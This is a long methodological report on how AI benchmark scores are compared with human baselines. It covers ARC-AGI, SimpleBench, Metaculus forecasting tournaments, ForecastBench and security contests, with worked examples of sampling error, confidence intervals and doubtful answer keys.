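Developers release new models every few months, but researchers may measure the human baseline only once, so they often compare a new model with people tested a year or two earlier. This hardly matters for everyday reasoning, because people don't get much better at it from year to year. In forecasting or security contests, a new group of people might do much better than the old one, partly because many of them now use AI. Researchers can test people again each season, which keeps the human score current but makes seasons harder to compare.

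### Human lines measured once

The human scores for ARC-AGI-2 date from its launch in 2025. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3%. By April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *AI benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77.1%, GPT-5.4 Pro 83.3% and GPT-5.5 85.0%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

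The date when models passed people depends on which human score they are compared with. Suppose the best model score rose in a straight line from 3% in mid-May 2025 to 85% in mid-April 2026.

| Human line | What it measures | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Outside estimate of the panel's average | Early December 2025 |
| 60% | ARC Prize's published average | Early January 2026 |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | Not by November 2026 |

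Scores jump when a company releases a new model, so the first two dates could be wrong by months, although both must fall between May 2025 and April 2026. Switching between the two averages moves the date by only about a month, because models were gaining more than seven points a month. The date moves by at least ten months if the 100% line is used instead.

The 100% line is a reasonable way to check whether some people can still do tasks that the model can't. Astra scored 95.8%, so it missed the equivalent of about five of the 120 tasks. But the 100% line can't show that people in general are still ahead.

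On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard harness rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the same article by Mowshowitz, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Both scores are below 100% but above 67%, the upper limit for the average participant on five of the easier public games. Models had therefore probably passed the average person by November with this harness, and by September with the one that keeps a model's reasoning between steps.

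Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to stay ahead of AI in action efficiency, even on games that an AI could finish, but that advantage lasted about six months.

SimpleBench is a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%. A November 2025 copy of the leaderboard lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%, a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.4% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Claude Fable later scored 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, but Tabbit could not recheck the original source. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out the claim that people outperform every tested model, which supports the view that a model has passed the baseline. The same page still describes a test on which people with "unspecialized (high school) knowledge outperform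 SOTA models".

The line comes from only nine people, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that they saw only some of the questions. According to Tabbit, each person answered 25 random questions. That makes about 225 answers, so one more correct answer would raise the human score by 0.4 points. Claude Fable was about four answers below the line, and Claude Fable 5.1 was six or seven above it. With a different nine people, an earlier or later model could easily have been the first to cross the line.

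### Testing people again each season

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Since 2024 it has run tournaments for AI forecasting bots and compared the best bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026.

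In that season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros forecast a random sample of 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 questions and formed a team from the top ten. If it had picked the bots that did best on the 99 questions the Pros forecast, the team would have included some that were just lucky.

For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The Pros had three days for each question and the advantage of being able to discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, so they always had the latest news, but they could not see the Pros' answers.

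Metaculus then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the Pros give an event an 80% chance, the bots give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score about −29 on that question. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
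|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval was calculated for this report from the published p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the probabilities the bots gave to the actual outcomes were, on a geometric average, roughly 18% lower than the Pros', while a score of −0.26 means they were about 0.3% lower.

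The summer result is a statistical tie, because chance could easily produce a gap that small. The true gap could still be about six points in either direction, so the teams may not be equally good. The gap showed no sign of closing over the first four seasons. Most of the improvement took place between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, but there are no scores from that period, so the timing of the change is also uncertain.

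Metaculus asks new questions each season, so easier questions for bots could in principle explain the change. A different mix of question types can't explain it, however, because the gap narrowed on all three types. Metaculus reports that between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bots' score went from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and from −23.2 to 3.5 on numeric ones. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in spring.

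The number of bots from which the bot team is chosen also grew, from 96 in Q2 2025 to 173 in spring 2026 and 274 in summer. Even if the typical bot had not improved, the ten best of 274 would probably be stronger than the ten best of 96. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, so the tie applies to a small group of the best bots.

The two teams' forecasts have also become more alike. The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of shared questions was similar (99 and 93), so the gap between the teams must have varied much less from question to question. Better bots could explain this, but so could Pros who consult language models. Metaculus hides the bots' forecasts from the Pros, but its published method contains no rule against Pros using AI themselves.

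### Professionals, ordinary users and the crowd's forecast

Two teams can tie even when their individual members are not evenly matched. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Wilson reports that only four did in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. So a typical Pro was still ahead of the best bot in spring, when the team result was already close, but by summer most Pros trailed at least one bot.

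Pros also forecast much better than the average Metaculus user. The site's *peer score* compares a forecaster's accuracy with everyone else's on the same questions, and zero is average. The *Community Prediction*, a median of all users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, has an average peer score of 14.8. According to Metaculus, it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016, so it beats nearly all the people whose forecasts go into it.

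A median can do this because extreme mistakes have little effect on it. Suppose five people give an event chances of 95%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and it happens. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses, the median forecast's score is about 19 points above the five people's average, mainly because the person who said 20% does so badly. Two of the five beat the median on this question, but they may be badly wrong on the next one.

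Peer scores from different contests aren't comparable. GreeneiBot2, the winning bot in spring, averaged 18.9 against other bots, while the Community Prediction averaged 14.8 against ordinary users, so the bot's higher score doesn't mean it forecast better.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, provides another human baseline. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished in the top two places.

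In the same summer, bots beat every human entrant in the Cup, while four Pros beat every bot in the controlled comparison. These results are compatible because the questions were different and the Pros may not have entered the Cup. The date when AI passed "Metaculus forecasters" could therefore depend on whether the comparison is with the average user, the Cup's best human, a typical Pro or the Pro team.

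### ForecastBench and its 2024 experts

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, has one human baseline from the general public and another from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The public's median forecast first ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but by October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd as better models joined the leaderboard.

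In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time.

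The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts on 21 July 2024 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single date. It adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection about teamwork is a good one. A new panel that worked alone would provide more recent forecasts but still leave out teamwork, a normal part of how superforecasters work. The Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

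The superforecasters and the AI systems have also answered different questions. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 questions from one round, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076 from 33 rounds. The Institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. Dominus tested whether the mix of questions had favored the superforecasters and found that correcting for it barely changed their result.

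The published scale creates a different problem. For market questions, the index is:

index = 100 × (1 − √(s + C))

Here s is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's on the same questions, so a negative s means the forecaster beat the market. C is the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. C changes as new questions resolve, and so does everyone's index.

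| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average squared error, C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' s | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

In the published figures, the superforecasters appear to have lost almost five points in four months, although their forecasts and their results relative to the market stayed the same. The leading AI system appears to have gained less than one point. With C fixed at its August value, the superforecasters would have had 75.6 on both dates, and the leading AI system would have risen from about 71.8 to 76.6. The gap therefore closed because AI improved. Changes in C don't affect the ranking on any single day, because C is the same for everyone.

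Part of each AI score on market questions also comes from people. Forecasters could see a market price from ten days before the forecast was due. A system that copied that price would score about 70.9. In the Institute's own runs, baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The superforecasters saw the price too, but an AI system that scores 70 on these questions may still have added nothing to the crowd's forecast.

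### How a crowd changes

A platform can publish a new human baseline every month from its logs, but its users change over time. Regular users improve with practice, and weak users tend to leave. Suppose a site has 50 strong users who solve 80% of the tasks they try and 50 weak users who solve 30%. If half of the weak users leave, the average rises from 55% to 63%, even though nobody has improved.

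A task's completion rate also goes up after contestants publish explanations of it, because later users can look them up or recognize the technique. A researcher can avoid this by using only the results from the original contest, but then has to compare each year's tasks with different tasks from earlier years.

AI use is harder to remove from the data because it affects new tasks too. If a share *a* of the users hand their tasks to a model, the measured human rate is approximately:

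measured rate = (1 − a) × rate without AI + a × rate with AI

Suppose people solve 40% of the tasks without AI and 90% with it. If 30% of them use AI, the measured human rate is 55%. A new model that solves 60% would appear to be only 5 points ahead of people, although it is 20 points ahead of people working alone. Its measured lead could shrink from one year to the next because more people were using similar models.

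### Human solve rates in security contests since 2024

The longest public series comes from picoCTF, a contest for students in which Anthropic entered Claude in 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, CyLab, runs the contest and has six years of records from a platform that stays open all year. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp break in the series in 2026.

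| Year | Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The top 50 teams all solved every task in 2026, so only speed separated them. A model that also solved everything could have placed anywhere from first to below 50th, depending on when it finished. Its percentile would mostly have measured speed, and would not be comparable with a percentile from 2021.

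Weaker teams improved as well. Across all teams, the solve rate for hard tasks rose from 5–7% in earlier years to above 18%. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard task, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. A fairly small share of teams using AI could have caused the rise in the solve rate. If teams without AI still solved 6% of the hard tasks and teams with AI solved all of them, the overall rate would reach 18% if 13% of teams used AI. If teams with AI solved half, 27% of teams would need to use it.

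Kearns and colleagues also report that the median time to first solve for hard tasks fell to five minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years. This is weaker evidence about the crowd because, if a first solve means the earliest one by any team, a single team with a fast AI agent could lower the time for every task.

The white paper has no direct observations of which tools people used, but it presents AI as the most plausible main cause and argues against three alternatives. The argument against leaked answers is good, because teams solved new tasks within minutes of the opening, while past leaks produced later clusters of solves among weaker teams. The argument against easier tasks relies on a judgement that the 2026 tasks were as difficult as earlier ones. The paper reports no solve rates for identical tasks in different years, which would have tested this directly.

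The third alternative is that 2026 attracted more talented people. Kearns and colleagues reply that everyone's performance should then have risen, but returning users improved less than before. Of 800 people who returned in 2022, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of 3,824 people whose second contest came after 2023. But a returning user's percentile falls automatically if newcomers get better, as Kearns and colleagues partly acknowledge. picoCTF also expanded its track for beginners in 2022. If this brought in more beginners, returning users would have moved up without improving, so the 84% may be unusually high. The drop to 41% is therefore poor evidence that AI stopped people from learning.

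Contestants' accounts are more consistent with AI use than with an influx of talent. Some picoCTF participants contacted CyLab because their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them without anyone checking. CyLab also logged large numbers of wrong submissions, made faster than a person could make them by hand. Agents like these change the solve rates and also make the share of correct submissions meaningless as a measure of human skill.

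Players in other contests widely report a jump in performance around January and February 2026, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. In one contest that season, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 tasks. The organisers of a contest for beginners told the researchers that they needed no AI policy because language models weren't much help, but the researchers' own agent later solved 20 of that contest's tasks in under ten minutes. An organiser's belief that a contest was human-only is therefore weak evidence that it was. The study relies on only three interviews and on observations by people who compete themselves, so it is better evidence of when performance jumped than of how much.

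Hack The Box has a shorter series from its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for company teams. Two teams completed every task in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* attributes neither change to AI, because the number and mix of tasks, the entrants, their preparation and their tools also changed.

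In 2026 the contest had 93 designated accounts for AI agents, 46 of them active. They submitted only 4.2% of the correct flags, so removing them would hardly change the overall solve rate. But 17 of the top 25 teams had such an account, so removing those teams would leave out most of the best performers. AI use may also have been higher than these accounts show, because a person can paste a task into a chatbot and submit the answer from an ordinary account.

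Together, these sources indicate that AI probably raised "human" solve rates substantially in 2026, but researchers can't use them to subtract its effect. Results from before 2023 give a cleaner human baseline, but only for old tasks, whose solutions may be in the models' training data. Solutions to new tasks are less likely to be there, but public contest results for those tasks may include a lot of AI work. Having a supervised panel of people solve new tasks avoids both problems but costs much more.

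### What a comparable series needs

The best way to tell whether contestants got better or tasks got easier is to reuse some tasks. Suppose 40% of contestants solved a set of private tasks in 2025 and 60% of a new group solved the same set in 2026. Under the Rasch model, the second group is about 0.8 units more able. A new task that 60% of the 2026 group solve is therefore about as hard as one that 40% of the 2025 group solved. The organisers have to keep the reused tasks secret and give them to people who haven't seen them, or practice and leaked solutions will also raise the solve rate.

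Retained tasks can also reveal a change in the tools people use. If people have only become more skilled, their odds of success should rise by a similar factor on each task. If almost everyone starts solving a few tasks while success rates on the others stay the same, contestants may have started using AI on the tasks it does well, or the solutions to those tasks may have leaked.

Every human score needs a date and a description of the group. A reader learns much more from "39 superforecasters, July 2024" than from "superforecasters". Organisers who update their scores should keep the old ones and recalculate the whole series if they change the scale, as the ForecastBench index shows.

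Contest organisers can separate the results of people who used AI, people who didn't and people whose use is unknown. Asking contestants is easy, but some will not answer truthfully, especially if the rules forbid AI. Organisers can check the answers by inviting a random sample of contestants to work on similar tasks under supervision. If the unsupervised group does much better, the public solve rate is not a fair measure of people working alone.

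Researchers should keep a model's harness, number of tries and tools the same from season to season, and report any improved set-up as a separate series. They can also rerun an old model on each new set of tasks. The old model doesn't improve with practice, so if its score rises under unchanged conditions, the new tasks are probably easier for models like it. An open-weight model is the safest choice because its developer can't withdraw it.

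Metaculus already does something similar with bots that use different models but nearly the same prompt each season. Its bot running o3 came second of 96 in Q2 2025. Metaculus reports that an o3 bot was outside the top 20 of 173 in spring 2026. The most likely reason is stronger competition, although the model's knowledge was also a year older. Older knowledge matters less for puzzles whose rules and answers don't depend on current events.

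## Estimating sampling error and checking a published comparison

If two of ten people solve a puzzle, the completion rate is 20%. Another ten people from the same population might include four solvers or none. This chance variation is called sampling error, and it is large for many of the human scores that researchers compare with those of models.

### Intervals for small samples

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For a completion rate, the Wilson interval works even with few attempts:

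interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With two solves in ten attempts, the numerator is 0.392 ± 0.314 and the denominator is 1.384. Dividing gives 0.283 ± 0.227, an interval of 6% to 51%.

| Solved | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
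| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 18% to 23% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails with samples this small. For two solves in ten it gives −5% to 45%, and for ten in ten it gives an interval of zero width. Two solves in ten is just enough to pass ARC Prize's two-person rule. The Wilson interval for such a task runs from hardly anyone being able to solve it to about half of people.

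A large log makes the interval narrower but doesn't remove selection bias. Suppose half of all adults could solve a puzzle, and those who could are twice as likely to visit the site as those who couldn't. Two-thirds of visitors would then solve it. With 20 solvers among 30 visitors, the interval is 49% to 81%, which still includes the true 50% for adults. With 100,000 visitors and the same solve rate, the interval is 66.4% to 67.0%, which excludes it.

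### People and tasks both vary

The Wilson formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if the same few people supply all of them. *WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) tested models on a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess how close it was in meaning. Three volunteers played the same 50 puzzles. A newcomer to this kind of game solved 48%, an occasional player 72% and a daily player 100%. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 62%.

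Together, the three volunteers solved 110 of 150 puzzles, or 73%. An interval based on the spread of their three scores runs from 9% to beyond 100%. Treating the puzzles as 150 independent attempts gives a narrower interval, 66% to 80%, which would put o4-mini below people, but only three people made those attempts. Even the wider interval assumes a random sample, whereas McDonald and Emami chose volunteers with different levels of experience. The result supports comparing o4-mini with each volunteer, but not with people in general.

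Tasks vary as well. If each person does the same number of tasks and each task gets the same number of answers, the standard error of the average score is:

standard error = √(a²/P + b²/T + c²/N)

P is the number of people, T the number of different tasks and N the total number of answers. The values a and b are the standard deviations of people's abilities and of task difficulty, both in percentage points, and c covers everything else. Suppose a is 15, b is 25 and c is 40. Three ways of collecting 600 answers then have very different errors:

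| Design | Error from people | Error from tasks | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, each doing the same 200 tasks | 8.7 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 60 people, each doing 10 of 200 tasks | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 120 people, each doing the same 5 tasks | 1.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

A formula that treats all 600 answers as independent would put the sampling error at about 2 points in every row. Resampling only the tasks would miss nearly all the error in the first design, and resampling only the people would miss nearly all of it in the third. When a model does the same tasks as the people, a hard set of tasks tends to lower both scores, so some of the error from sampling tasks cancels out of the difference between them, but the error from sampling people does not.

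The Dutch word puzzles are close to the first design. Van Noord and Voors calculated the intervals for their models by resampling the 200 puzzles. The two people who did the whole test scored 49.5% and 61.0%, so the choice of person alone could change the human score by more than ten points. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4.1, at 59.2%, was better than a typical Dutch speaker. That uncertainty hardly matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 88.8% with maximum reasoning.

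*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, treats the human average as exact. Nine practitioners answered 40 questions and scored between 25% and 67.5%, with a mean of 45%. Six of 29 models scored significantly above 45% in a test that allowed for the models' sampling error but not the people's. If the nine human scores were roughly bell-shaped, a confidence interval for their mean, estimated from the range, would be about 34% to 56%.

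No model was significantly better than the best practitioner, but this is weak evidence that the best practitioner was as good as the top models. On 40 questions, a score of 67.5% has an interval of 52% to 80%. The highest of nine scores is also probably due in part to luck.

El Assadi and colleagues give intervals for all their human scores, an improvement on most benchmarks. Besides language models, they tested 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The best embedding model's score fell outside the human interval on 14 of 26 combinations of task and language.

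For seven of those 14, however, the interval is just the range between two annotators' scores. This is too narrow to be the "conservative bound" that El Assadi and colleagues call it, because there is only a 50% chance that a population's median lies between the scores of two people drawn from it at random. Some of the seven gaps are still too large to dismiss, such as 84.6 against 49.2 on sorting academic papers by topic. But the two annotators on that task agreed no more than chance would predict, so the official grouping is probably not the only correct one.

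### Wei and colleagues' review

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to systematically review 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models. They based the checklist on their own recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, which drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

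According to the lay summary of *Position*, most comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people (SimpleBench's nine participants are a typical case), or in effect gave people and models different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, adds convenience samples and missing estimates of uncertainty to the problems it cites from the review.

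A checklist applied to published papers can't always distinguish a bad test from a good one described badly. In either case, the paper doesn't give readers enough information to support the comparison. The distinction matters more to the researchers, who can fix a poor description without testing anyone again.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* shows how specific such a description can be. It asks developers to state what resources people had during the test, and to justify the summary score they chose for humans if it is neither a mean nor the measure used for the model. If there is no human baseline, it asks them to explain why one was not appropriate or feasible and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

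### Whether rigorous baselines cost too much

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives practical reasons not to rely on human baselines. Good human data are expensive, slow to collect, and hard to reproduce at the scale needed to keep up with new models. Hiring people online is cheaper, but workers on sites such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk may submit answers written by AI, a problem also seen in recent security contests.

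At about $130 each, the show-up payments for ARC Prize's 458 participants would total roughly $60,000, before bonuses, staff and rent. Most university groups could not afford to repeat such a study for every benchmark.

But many improvements take little work. It takes almost no effort to report how many people took part, publish each person's score and calculate an interval. Spreading the same number of answers over more people can reduce the error without increasing the hours of testing, as in the second design above, although 60 people take more work to recruit and instruct than three. A human baseline also doesn't have to be repeated for every model if the tasks stay secret and the population's skills change slowly.

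Romero and colleagues propose a cheaper way to make a baseline more representative. They give a language model a tested group's success rate and description, and ask it to estimate the rate for the world's population. They checked the method by predicting results for a full sample from its subgroups, and report low errors for the best versions. This tests the method well for the populations in their data, but it can't confirm estimates for people who haven't been tested. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who use AI in place of participants often check its answers against small human samples as though those samples were reliable.

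### When people disagree with the answer key

A larger sample can't fix a benchmark whose official answers are doubtful. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) retested people on nine benchmarks about social situations, morality, humor and similar subjects. They drew 30 items from each and recruited 117 people through Prolific, who gave 2,685 responses, or about ten per item. Participants rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, and then rated their confidence.

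On average, people's responses matched the official labels 69.7% of the time. Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. One such remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," has the official label "unsupportive", but participants gave it a mean supportiveness rating of 69.4, with a standard deviation of 21.6. If ten people rated it, the interval for the mean is about 54 to 85, so the typical response was probably supportive.

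A label that seven people in ten agree with is still the majority view, so the 69.7% doesn't mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless participants or from converting ratings into right and wrong answers. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on subjective topics, so their result is weak evidence about benchmarks in mathematics or programming.

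Wrong or arbitrary labels can make a model look superhuman. In El Assadi and colleagues' emotion task, people matched the official label 45.8% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only 52.1% of the texts. The best embedding model scored 75.4%. (The paper's text gives 87.1%, but that is the model's average over four English classification tasks.) All nine language models scored below people. If the embedding model scored higher because it was better at recognizing emotions, we might expect at least some of the language models to beat people too. This pattern fits El Assadi and colleagues' explanation that the high scores probably come from reproducing the dataset's labeling habits.

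Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of human answers with the distribution of a model's answers. If 60% of people call an act acceptable, a model that always says "acceptable" matches the majority but misses the disagreement. They also want benchmarks to record how unsure each person is, base tasks on psychological theory, and use more realistic situations. They limit this advice to tests of whether a model is *human-like*, meaning that its judgements, errors and doubts resemble people's. Copying human mistakes would be no advantage in a test of whether a model can prove theorems.

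### Questions to ask about a comparison

A reader can check most claims that a model is above or below human level with seven questions:

1. Who were the people, how many were there, and how were they chosen?
2. Which people and attempts count in the score?
3. Did the people and the model do the same tasks, with comparable time, tries, tools and information?
4. Do the two scores measure the same thing?
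5. Are the official answers right, and could anyone have seen them beforehand?
6. How large is the sampling error, counting both people and tasks, for both scores?
7. When were the people and the model tested?

*Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) is a good example to check. In the game, a player starts at one Wikipedia article and has to reach another by clicking links. Hickey and colleagues conclude that no model significantly outperformed people, that the best models had a comparable success rate, and that people needed fewer steps.

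Nine people played 109 games on the English Wikipedia, about 12 each. Hickey and colleagues describe the human test without saying how they recruited the players or how much experience the players had with the game. Experience could matter a lot, because an experienced player knows to head first for a broad article, such as one about a country. Players reported their own successes, which may have raised the human score slightly.

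The researchers drew pairs of articles at random and removed any pair that wasn't connected by a chain of links. No two people played the same game, so a low score could be due to a weak player or hard games. It is also unclear whether the 100 games that GPT-4o played were among the 109 that people played.

People had ten minutes per game and no step limit, while models had 100 steps and no time limit. A person taking 100 steps in ten minutes would have six seconds per article, so people probably had the stricter limit. But the models couldn't return to an article, and the language models saw only the titles of up to 500 links for GPT models and 200 for the others. The researchers also left out the link boxes at the bottom of Wikipedia pages, which the human players may have been able to use.

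Success means reaching the target, which is an objective result, so there is no doubtful answer key. GPT-4o succeeded in 71% of its games, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 64%. The table of success rates has no row for people. Their rate is shown on a chart as a band extending one standard deviation either side. A reader who mistakes the band for a 95% interval will think the human score is about twice as precise as it is.

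If people succeeded about 70% of the time, 109 independent games would give an interval of 61% to 78%. GPT-4o would have needed a lead of about 12 points to be significantly better. So GPT-4o could be several points better or worse than people, even though no model significantly outperformed them. Differences between players would widen the interval. If their true success rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would rise from 4.4 points to about 6.5.

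Hickey and colleagues count steps only in successful games. A model that wandered for 95 steps before reaching the target counts as a slow success, while a person on the same route would probably have run out of time and counted as a failure. The time limit therefore removes people's longest games from their average and exaggerates their lead in efficiency. Hickey and colleagues partly address this by repeating an analysis and treating games more than ten steps longer than the shortest route as unknown. Human step counts still followed a different pattern from the models', which supports the researchers' view that people play differently but doesn't show how large people's lead would be under equal limits.

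The paper came out in October 2026, but the newest models it names as comparable to people, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025. Its result is a reasonable estimate for those models but weak evidence about current ones.

Hickey and colleagues could resolve most of the remaining doubts without testing anyone again by publishing a table with 109 rows, giving the player, the two articles, the time, the number of steps and the result. Readers could then calculate the human success rate, see how much the nine players differed, and compare people with models on any games both played.
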